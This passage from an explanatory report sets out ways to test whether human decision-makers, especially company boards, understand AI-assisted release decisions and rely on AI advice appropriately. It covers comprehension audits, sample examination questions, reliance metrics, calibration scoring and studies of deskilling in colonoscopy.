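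1. She claims that her understanding is sufficient to make the decision on the basis of the experts' document.
2. She divides the claim into four, one for each object: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and the choice of frame.
3. She gives evidence of the five capabilities for each object, filling in the grid of 20 cells, and marks where she relies on direct grasp and where on warranted deference.
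4. She fills in the register of what she does not grasp. For each gap that the decision depends on, she has to close it, defer to someone for stated reasons or decline to decide.
5. She records any unease and investigates it. If it survives, it becomes an objection to the case.
6. The process ends in a verdict that her understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations or insufficient. Along the way, her concerns can send the experts back to revise their document or lead the organisation to change the decision.

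Barrett and colleagues wrote tests of a decision-maker's understanding for their invented robotics company. The tests are deliberately demanding, so that she can't pass just by agreeing with a coherent document. In one, she explains the system to a colleague without notes, and passes if the colleague can then restate the hazards and controls correctly. In another, an expert secretly prepares six changes, such as halving the number of human overseers, and the decision-maker has to predict the effects of at least five, either correctly or with good reasoning. In a third, she has 90 minutes without AI to go through the system using prompt words such as "partial" and "assumed", a technique from industrial hazard analysis. She passes if she finds at least two new and credible objections.

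When they filled in the statements, even people who had helped build the case found gaps in their understanding. One team member admitted not understanding where the case's safety target of 1 in 10,000 came from, although the decision depended on it. Another was wary because the argument seemed so complete, and observed that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

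Marking is the weakest part of the design. In several tests, the decision-maker marks her own answer or the project group agrees on a mark. Self-marking has the same problem as self-ratings, and people who built the case together are likely to share blind spots. A board should bring in an outside marker for every test that counts.

### An examination that can stop a release

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose an oral examination with consequences. They designed it for research teams at AI companies, where AI already writes most of the new code.

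The auditors are experts, preferably from outside, who spend months inside the company following its work. They choose a piece of research to examine, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They may choose it at random, because it is important, or because there are signs that nobody has read it closely. They study the code and the decision records before telling the team that its work was chosen. They meet with the team soon afterward, so that it has no time to study what it doesn't know.

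During the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. They must say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.

The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, but only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. The auditors do not expect anyone to explain the inner workings of the AI model beyond what the industry understands.

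There are three grades:

| Grade | When the auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | For every important aspect, at least one person can answer adequately | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The gap is in a less important area, or a colleague who left took the knowledge with them | A deadline for closing the gap |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of weak understanding in an important area | The company pauses release of everything that depends on the work, including for internal use |

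The pause lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause normally stays in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the work pauses as if the team had failed.

In one of two fictional audits meant to show how the grading works, a team leader correctly describes a program that ranks test runs and promotes the best one. When asked about runs that stop early, the leader says the program leaves them out. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be promoted. The team fails because of this gap in the leader's understanding, which came to light only through follow-up questions.

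In the other example, an engineer got a strange result, ran the test again and reported only the second run. The engineer can describe the possible causes but admits having no good reason for discarding the first result. That team passes, because the auditors grade understanding and treat poor scientific judgement as a separate problem. The same distinction applies to a board, where a member may fully understand her reasons for an unwise vote.

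Nobody has shown that either proposal measures understanding in practice. Barrett and colleagues have not tried their tests, and no company has run a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which auditors grade separately and should agree on at least 90% of their ratings. Agreement would show that the grades are consistent. But Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't.

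One way to tell these apart is to include people whose level of understanding the tester already knows. A few volunteers could read only the AI's summary, while others spend a day with the source documents. If the two groups get similar scores, the examination isn't measuring understanding.

### A sample examination for the board

Suppose the AI's briefing recommends selling the fictional company's medical model directly to vetted hospitals. The AI estimates a 1% chance of serious misuse this way, compared with 3% if the company sells through resellers, who know less about their customers. It arrived at 1% because an outside laboratory found no working attack in the two days it had, and because hospitals are supposed to let only vetted staff log in.

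An examiner could ask each member one question per capability, worth up to two points:

| Capability | Question | Weak answer (0 points) | Strong answer (2 points) | One point each for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | What does the 1% estimate depend on most? | "The laboratory tested the model thoroughly." | "On hospitals controlling who logs in. The laboratory found no attack, but two days is too short for that to mean much." | The login assumption; why the laboratory's result is weak support |
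| Explain | How does selling only to vetted hospitals reduce misuse? | "Hospitals are trusted partners with strong safeguards." | "An attacker would need a staff account. If someone makes odd requests, the hospital can trace them and we can close the account." | Harder access; a faster response |
| Predict | A hospital chain lets outside contractors share staff accounts. What changes? | "The risk goes up a bit." | "We no longer know who is using the model, so the risk moves towards the resellers' 3%. The number of patients helped hardly changes." | The effect on misuse and its cause; what stays the same |
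| Challenge | What is the best argument against the recommendation? | "AI in medicine is always risky." | "Every option sells the full model. A version that only reads scans might help most of these patients at far less risk, and the briefing never considers it." | A specific objection that the experts accept; which part of the case it weakens |
| Revise | What would turn your "release" into a "hold", and a "hold" into a "release"? | "Serious new evidence, either way." | "I'd hold if a trial hospital couldn't tell us who had used the model. If we were on hold, I'd release once a second laboratory had tried for a month and found no attack." | One observable finding in each direction |

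Someone who has memorised the briefing could do reasonably well on the first two questions. Memorising it doesn't prepare her in the same way for the Predict question, because she first hears about the contractors in the examination. The Revise question works only if the briefing doesn't already list what would reverse the recommendation. If it does, the examiner should ask for a finding that isn't on the list. A follow-up such as "How would we find that out?" helps with every question.

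The points don't depend on how the member votes, so someone who would rather hold answers the same questions and can earn the same points. On the Reason question, she could also earn both points through warranted deference, by saying what role the laboratory's work plays, why she trusts it and what fails if it is wrong. Deference should earn nothing on the Revise question, because only she can say what would change her vote.

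Two graders mark the answers against the experts' answer key. A simple rule for passing would be at least one point on every question and both points for Revise. If one member scores 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1 and another scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, both have six points out of ten, but only the second passes. The first can recite the case well but scored zero on what the contractors would do to it, and earned only one point for Revise.

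The examiner could also ask why the board is deciding whether to sell this model now, and not something else. This question covers the choice of frame, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a separate requirement. A member who has no answer should not pass, even if she did well on the other questions. At about six minutes per question, the examination takes just over half an hour per member, or about five hours for the board.

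### Fluency, cramming, refusal and teamwork

Articulate people may score higher than their understanding warrants. In a comprehension audit, the auditors repeat each answer back to check that they have understood it, and they make allowances for anxiety, disability and speaking a second language. Fixed scoring points help too, because a phrase like "trusted partners with strong safeguards" earns no points, however good it sounds. A board could also give the graders anonymous transcripts, though good phrasing could still sway them.

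The tester can check how much fluency affects the examination scores by having someone who doesn't know the scores rate each transcript for eloquence alone. The tester then compares the scores with those ratings and with the share of planted errors that each person catches. If the scores correlate much more strongly with eloquence than with error-catching, the questions need rewriting. This comparison needs a larger pool than nine people.

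Cramming for the examination is a more serious problem for an audit than for a board. Auditors want to know whether the team understood the work when they approved it, so anything the team learns afterwards distorts the result. That is why Bodkin and colleagues want short notice, follow-up questions and records from the time of approval. But a board benefits when a director studies the case the night before an examination, provided that she hasn't voted yet. The examination should therefore take place after members have read the briefing and before they vote. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the prospect of an audit to make people check their work more carefully, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable did so. If so, audit results will overstate how well people understand decisions that nobody examines.

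People examined after the vote may invent reasons they did not have at the time. The written first judgement offers some protection. If a member gives a main reason that is not on her form, the examiner can ask when she first thought of it. She may legitimately have picked it up from the briefing. A late examination can also unfairly underestimate what a member understood, because people forget. One of the designers in Ma and colleagues' study spent the session asking good questions about the concepts involved but could not recall the specifics afterwards.

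Senior people may refuse to explain and defend a decision without AI. As precedent, Bodkin and colleagues point to existing rules for nuclear plant operators, drug manufacturers and company accounts that certify people's knowledge or make them vouch for it. The precedent is weaker for senior people, because executives who certify a company's accounts only sign a statement, while nuclear operators sit examinations. The rules also cover systems that people understand much better than they understand AI.

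Under the audit proposal, results cannot affect performance reviews, and a missed meeting counts as a failure until it is held. Without a penalty for absence, the members who expect to do badly have the most reason to stay away, and the average result of those who attend will overstate the board's understanding. Adopting the rule before any particular release is at stake would help, as would having the chair go first. It is unclear whether directors would agree to this.

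The last objection is that no single person understands a complex decision, so individuals shouldn't be examined separately. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and pass a team if at least one member can answer for each important aspect. That standard is reasonable for engineers who built something together, but too lenient for a board. Suppose a board of nine is asked five questions, and each member has a 30% chance of being able to answer any given question, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member can answer a given question is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. The chance that the board can cover all five is 0.96⁵, or about 81%, even though the average member can answer only one or two of them.

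In reality, some questions are hard for everybody, which lowers that figure. But the collective standard still shows only that the members have the knowledge between them, and each member casts her own vote. A board could use the collective standard for the technical parts and still require every voting member to answer the Revise question herself. Each member would also have to name the colleague she relies on for each part she can't explain, so that the examiner can ask that colleague.

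## Measuring whether reliance matches the AI's reliability

Board members accept part of the basis for any release decision without checking it, and much of that part comes from the AI. Appropriate reliance means following the AI's advice when it is right and keeping one's own view when the advice is wrong. To measure this, a tester compares a member's first judgement with the AI's advice and her final answer. The tester also has to know whether the advice was right, which is easy in a laboratory but hard in a boardroom.

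Asking members how much they rely on the AI is no substitute for measuring how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation.

### Weight of advice

Suppose the board wants to know how likely it is that someone will get past the medical model's safeguards within three months of release. A member first says 20%. The AI's briefing says 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she travelled:

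weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first) = (50 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.75

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. This is the most common measure of advice-taking, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025). It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are close, a small revision can produce an extreme weight. For example, someone who starts at 58%, hears 60% and ends at 62% gets a weight of 2.

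Researchers usually deal with this by dropping small gaps and capping extreme values, but the choice of method can change the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts with advice from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. The average weights were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.44, respectively. Fitting one pooled weight for each source instead gave 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for the personal AI, reversing their order. The margins of error overlapped widely, so neither order is good evidence of a real difference. Averages also hide how individuals behave. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved two-fifths of the way toward the advice, or that four people in ten adopted it outright and the other six ignored it.

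The bigger problem is that the weight measures how much the advice influenced the member, not whether it should have. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection. The member's weight of advice is 0.75 whether her revision made her estimate more accurate or less. If a careful review of the evidence would put the chance of an attack at 55%, the revision cut her error from 35 points to 5. If the review would put it at 10%, the same revision increased her error from 10 points to 40.

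The weight people give to advice can still help show what influences them. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that information indicating the adviser's quality was the only unique predictor of that weight. A tester could accurately describe the AI's record to the board for one topic where it does well and another where it does badly, then see whether the weight changes. A member who gives the same weight to the advice on both topics isn't using the record.

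### The two reliance ratios

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ratios that take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

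Suppose a member answers 50 yes-or-no questions about release decisions, and the experts know all the answers:

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Questions | What she did | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 26 | Kept her answer | 26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Kept her answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | Switched on 9 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | Held firm on 2 | 2 |

Her relative AI reliance is 9/12, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 2/8, or 0.25. She usually takes good advice, but she also abandons most of her right answers when the AI disagrees with them.

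The usual summaries would hide this. She ends up agreeing with the AI on 45 of the 50 questions (90%), but she already agreed with it on 30 of those before she saw its advice. The AI alone would have scored 76%, so the rise in her accuracy from 68% to 74% is less of a success than it looks.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that people who agree with an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows it on seven. If the three recommendations she rejects are the three wrong ones, she gets every decision right. If she rejects three of the right ones, she scores 40%. If she chooses at random which seven to follow, her expected score is 58%. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among professionals. Across more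 than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians, agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied a lot between medical tasks.

The ratios need to be read together. The member in the example switched on 75% of the disputed questions where the AI was right (9 of 12) and on 75% of those where it was wrong (6 of 8), so she did no better than if she had switched at random at the same rate. Adding the two ratios and subtracting one gives the difference between the two switching rates. Here the difference is zero, and for someone who always made the right choice it would be one.

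This check changes the interpretation of some published results. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, about 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Relative self-reliance averaged 0.72 and relative AI reliance 0.30, which means that people switched about 28% of the time when the advice was wrong and 30% of the time when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly reflects how rarely people switched at all. When the AI also highlighted the words that had led to its verdict, people switched 31% of the time when the advice was wrong and 39% when it was right, so the highlighting may have helped them slightly to tell right advice from wrong.

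Reporting only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can hide a drawback. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations listing features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A tester who looked only at relative AI reliance would have recommended the examples.

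The ratios are imprecise for a board because they use only 20 of the 50 answers. Two out of eight, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. The ratios also leave out the four questions on which the member and the AI made the same mistake. These shared mistakes are worth counting separately, because *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

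### Comparison with a rational decision-maker

The two ratios score each choice by its outcome. A member who follows a usually reliable AI loses marks if the AI is wrong, even when nothing in the documents suggests a mistake. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance confuses knowing how often the AI is right with knowing when it is right.

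The confusion can produce contradictory diagnoses. Suppose a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. She seems to have followed the AI too little, since she would have done better by always following it. But if a researcher reviews her mistakes one by one, most of them may be cases where she accepted wrong advice, which suggests that she followed it too much.

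Guo and colleagues separate the two abilities by comparing people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information. The calculation needs four scores, illustrated here with the 20 questions on which the member and the AI disagreed. Suppose the documents support the AI on ten of these questions, and it is right on nine of those ten. The documents contradict the AI on the other ten, and it is right on three of them.

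| Score | How to get it | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow whichever is better overall, here the AI | 12 |
| Benchmark | Follow the AI on the ten questions where the documents support it, and keep the first answer on the rest | 9 + 7 = 16 |
| Benchmark at her rate of following | Follow the AI on 15 questions, as she did, but choose the best 15 | 14 |
| Her actual score | Follow the AI on 15 questions, whichever she chose | 11 |

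The third score is 14, the number of right answers a rational decision-maker could expect if she had to follow the AI 15 times. She would first follow it on the ten supported questions and get nine right. She would then have to follow it on five of the contradicted questions, where she could expect 1.5 right answers, and would keep her own view on the last five, where she could expect 3.5.

The most that anyone could gain from combining the two sources is 16 − 12, or four right answers. Guo and colleagues express the losses as shares of this amount:

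reliance loss = (16 − 14) ÷ 4 = 0.5

discrimination loss = (14 − 11) ÷ 4 = 0.75

The member follows the AI too often, 15 times in 20 when the ideal was 10, but she loses more by following it on the wrong questions. The benchmark also shows what a fair pass mark would be, since even the rational decision-maker gets four questions wrong and would have a relative AI reliance of 0.75 and a relative self-reliance of 0.88. The member's relative AI reliance is also 0.75, so her whole shortfall is in self-reliance.

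The two losses call for different remedies. Telling a member how often the AI has been right may correct a reliance loss, but to reduce a discrimination loss she has to get better at judging individual claims. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions in which explanations had not helped and the original researchers suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, which asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, deciding before seeing the AI's advice brought people closer to the ideal rate of following it but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

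The distinction matters whenever someone offers the board a tool meant to improve reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study did not detect a difference between the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice and their effect on how often people followed wrong advice. If an AI is right most of the time, anything that makes people follow it more, such as a more confident tone, will improve a score like this.

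Guo and colleagues' method assumes that the person chooses between their own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover a board that invents a compromise. It also requires an estimate of how often the AI is right given each pattern of evidence. Researchers can estimate this from thousands of similar cases, but when every case is unique, the estimate can credit the rational decision-maker with knowledge that nobody could have had. Guo and colleagues handled this by calculating an upper limit and checking it against a version that grouped similar cases. A board would make too few decisions for either calculation, so experts would have to judge how strongly the documents counted against each piece of advice.

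### Confidence and the Brier score

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure a member was, and a board needs to know whether it can rely on a statement like "we are 90% sure." People are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. The Brier score measures the overall accuracy of probability forecasts, including their calibration, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, the tester subtracts each stated probability from the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), squares the difference, and averages the squares across all forecasts.

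Suppose four members each make ten forecasts about the same events, and six of the events happen:

| Member's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% every time | (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 60% every time | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24 |
| 80% for five events, of which four happen, and 40% for the other five, of which two happen | 0.20 |

The overconfident member does worse than the one who says 50% to everything. The last two members are both perfectly calibrated, but the fourth is more useful because her forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A tester should therefore report calibration and the Brier score together, since a member can be well calibrated by giving the same answer every time.

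AI advice can make people's calibration much worse. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not count as sensible use of a reliable tool.

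In every experiment, people with access to the AI said "I don't know" far less often, and it made little difference whether they had asked for its advice. When the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, as a briefing does, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

In one of the experiments, 812 people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. In half the groups, people won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

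| Group | Average confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI available, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% |

People's confidence roughly matched their accuracy without the AI. With the AI, accuracy fell, but confidence nearly doubled when money was at stake and rose even more when it wasn't. If every answer had carried its group's average confidence, the Brier scores with no money at stake would have been about 0.20 without the AI and 0.52 with it. This comparison is rough because it counts withheld answers as incorrect.

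Putting money at stake helped a little. People consulted the AI less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and got more answers right, but they did not decline to answer significantly more often. In the next experiment, which showed a reminder of the stakes with every question, they did decline significantly more often. Even then, people with AI declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it.

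A board deals with harder questions than film trivia, and its AI is right far more often than the AI in these experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. They also suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged guessing, because fewer people declined to answer in the experiment that asked this, even without AI.

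Their payment rule is worth copying, but with a larger penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, answering raises the expected score whenever one is more than 50% sure, which is too low a bar for a release decision. If a wrong answer loses three points, the expected score is p − 3(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right, and this is positive only when p is above 75%. The tester can set the penalty to match how sure the board ought to be before it acts. A member who declines to answer when less sure than that will then outscore one who always answers.

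### When nobody knows whether the advice was right

Every measure so far except the weight of advice requires the tester to know who was right. In strategy the tester often can't know this and has to score something else. If the AI recommends releasing the medical model and a member who first wanted to hold changes her mind, nobody can say whether she belongs among the 12 cases or the 8. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. Most metrics of appropriate reliance come from tasks with a fixed right answer, and the review calls metrics for AI output without one "highly underexplored".

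**Checkable sub-claims.** Many of the briefing's 40 claims have a right answer, even though the recommendation as a whole may not. Members can judge a selection of these claims before and after seeing the AI's version. The tester should choose claims that take some reasoning, such as whether the laboratory's results support a low estimate of misuse. Members would have no initial view on a simple fact such as how many days the laboratory had. This substitute takes the least effort and is the only one that yields results before the vote.

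If a member judges 25 claims per briefing and disagrees with the AI on five, collecting the 20 disagreements in the example above takes four briefings, or a year of meetings. Pooling all nine members' judgments adds less information than the larger count suggests, because they are all reacting to the same few mistakes. The AI may also be most reliable on the claims that experts can check. A member who rightly learns to trust its arithmetic may then trust its predictions of how attackers will behave, and the score would not show this.

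**Forecasts that resolve within months.** The earlier question about an attack on the safeguards gets an answer three months after release. The Brier score can then settle whether the member was right to move from 20% to 50%:

| | First estimate (20%) | Final estimate (50%) | AI's advice (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gets past the safeguards | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Nobody does | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

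One outcome proves little, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. If the AI's 60% estimate were exactly right, members would need about 16 independent questions with shifts this large before the average improvement was twice its standard error, and more questions if the shifts were smaller.

Forecasts are the most trustworthy substitute because they are scored against actual events instead of other people's opinions. However, a forecast about what happens after release never resolves if the board holds back the model, and the most important harms may take years to appear. The tester can add questions that resolve regardless of the board's decision, such as whether a rival's similar model will suffer a serious attack by June. But as with the public forecasting tournaments, skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones.

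A panel of independent experts can read the same documents and judge whether the evidence available at the time supported the AI's advice. This works for almost any question, including long-range ones, and it suits Guo and colleagues' approach because the verdict depends on what was known at the time rather than on how the decision turned out. As when writing the answer key, the experts should work without seeing the AI's answer and leave questions of value to the board.

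An expert panel makes mistakes, which limit how high any member being tested can score. Suppose the AI is right in 60% of the disagreements and the panel misjudges one in five of its recommendations at random. A member who made the right choice every time would then appear to have a relative AI reliance of 0.86 and a relative self-reliance of only 0.73. The scores are more misleading if the experts make the same mistakes as the AI, because a member who notices what both missed will seem to be rejecting good advice. It helps to ask each expert for the probability that the AI is right instead of a verdict. If the panel puts that probability at 55%, neither following nor rejecting the AI should lower a member's score much. If the experts' estimates differ widely, the tester can leave the question out.

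A board can't simply average these substitutes, because each measures reliance on a different kind of advice. The best plan is probably to score sub-claims at every test, collect forecasts in the background until there are enough, and save the expensive panel for the few judgements that the decision depends on. A difference between the results is also a finding, for example if a member handles the sub-claims well but the panel finds that she accepts weak strategic arguments.

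### Good reliance without understanding

A person can learn when to trust an adviser without understanding the subject. Most people rightly trust tomorrow's weather forecast more than one for ten days ahead, but few could explain how air pressure produces rain.

Suppose the AI makes 20 claims about test results, of which 19 are right, and 20 claims that some cost will stay under a limit, of which only six are right. A member who has noticed the pattern accepts every claim about test results and rejects every claim about costs. She therefore accepts 19 of the 25 right claims and rejects 14 of the 15 wrong ones. She could achieve this excellent result without opening a source document or knowing what any of the tests were for.

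What she has learned is valuable. If she can state the pattern and say where the figures come from, her trust in the test results is a good example of warranted deference. But this knowledge is about the AI, and she can't rely on it when the AI changes or when a test result is wrong for a reason the documents reveal. It also doesn't help her judge whether the company should be selling the model.

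A member with poor ratios may still understand the decision. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern. A member who sensibly follows a better-informed AI whose errors are random will have a relative self-reliance of zero, however well she understands the case.

A tester can find out why a member scored well by adding claims that break the pattern. In the example, these would be several wrong claims about test results, which the laboratory's own report contradicts, and several correct claims about costs, which the invoices confirm. A member who has learned only which topics to trust will misjudge both kinds. One who reads the evidence will judge most of them correctly, and the tester can then ask her why each one matters to the decision.

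## Measuring how understanding changes over repeated use

A board member who reads the evidence carefully today may read it less carefully after two years of good AI briefings. Lin and colleagues' Capability–Comprehension Gap describes slow change of this kind, which testing her once can't detect. If she scores 62% on an unaided defence, the tester can't tell whether she used to score 80% or has always scored 62%. A withdrawal test therefore measures her before and after a period of AI use.

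### How the withdrawal test works

The test has four steps:

1. Everyone answers questions about a simulated decision without AI.
2. The tester randomly assigns half of them to work with AI for a set period, such as six months. The others do the same work without it.
3. The tester takes the AI away.
4. Everyone answers new questions, as hard as the first ones, again without AI.

Suppose the average scores are:

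| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Others | 70 | 74 | +4 |

effect of AI use = (62 − 70) − (74 − 70) = −12 points

Testing only the AI users would show a loss of 8 points. The comparison group gained 4 points, perhaps from practice at the test or from six more months in the job, so the estimated effect of AI use is a loss of 12 points. If each group has 30 people and individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on that estimate is about 6 points either way.

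The tester needs two sets of questions, because people remember questions they have already answered. Half of each group should start with set A and half with set B. If everyone took A first and B happened to be 5 points harder, the AI users would seem to fall by 13 points and the others by 1. The difference between the groups would still be 12 points, but the change measured within each group would be off by 5.

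The comparison group also has to stay off AI, which is hard to enforce. In pilot studies for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the programmers in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. If a quarter of the comparison group works the same way as the AI users, a true effect of −12 points would be measured as −9. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by recruiting elsewhere and checking screen recordings.

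### Losing a skill, never gaining it and trying less hard

A 12-point gap can have several causes. A member may have lost a skill she had last year, such as finding the weak assumption in a case. A newcomer who has had AI since her first meeting may never have gained the skill. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that people develop abilities by attempting, failing and revising. If an AI does this for someone who is still learning, she neither uses the ability nor develops it. Or a member may still have the skill but give up after a minute because she is used to immediate answers.

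In the example, the AI users fell 8 points below their starting score, which suggests they lost skill or made less effort. They also missed the 4 points that the others gained, which suggests they missed out on learning. To tell these explanations apart, the tester can record how long people spend on each question and how many they skip, and offer a reward for doing well on the final test to a randomly chosen half of them. If the reward closes most of the gap, the main problem was lack of effort.

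### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using such a system for some examinations in late 2021. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

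The study measured a fall like the AI users' fall from 70 to 62, but it had no comparison group to show what would have happened to similar doctors without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills through AI, and notes that the seasons or a changing mix of patients might explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that two other measures did not fall significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

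Some of these objections are weaker than they look. The share of male patients rose from 38% to 45%, but doctors find more adenomas in men, so this should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This fall of about 20% was not statistically significant, but it was roughly as large, proportionally, as the fall in the main measure. Only the number of advanced adenomas stayed level, and these are too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable change.

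The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell among most of the doctors, with larger drops in centres where rates had been higher. The second pattern is weak evidence, because an unusually high rate tends to be followed by a more ordinary one anyway.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their trial in advance and followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

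| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The less experienced doctors' apparent lasting gain of 4.4 percentage points largely reflects who did the examinations. The three with the lowest detection rates did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so they had less weight in the group's overall rate. The average of the seven doctors' individual rates fell from 31.8% to 30.1%.

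Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies can be reconciled if the loss is temporary, which it may be. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients during the months when they worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A tester should therefore measure unaided performance both while people are using AI in their normal work and after they stop. For a board, the test during normal use is closer to the real danger, which is a serious AI mistake while people are routinely using it.

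The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The trial also had no group that never used AI, and an average of 17 months separated the less experienced doctors' first and last phases. If they would otherwise have improved in that time, an unchanged result conceals a loss. The same uncertainty applies to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite as more encouraging. In that study, detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved faster.

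Finding polyps is a visual task, so these results may not carry over to strategy. Margondai and colleagues regard aviation as the best-established guide. Research on pilots suggests that automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to stay aware of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those abilities are closer to what a board needs.

### Giving up sooner

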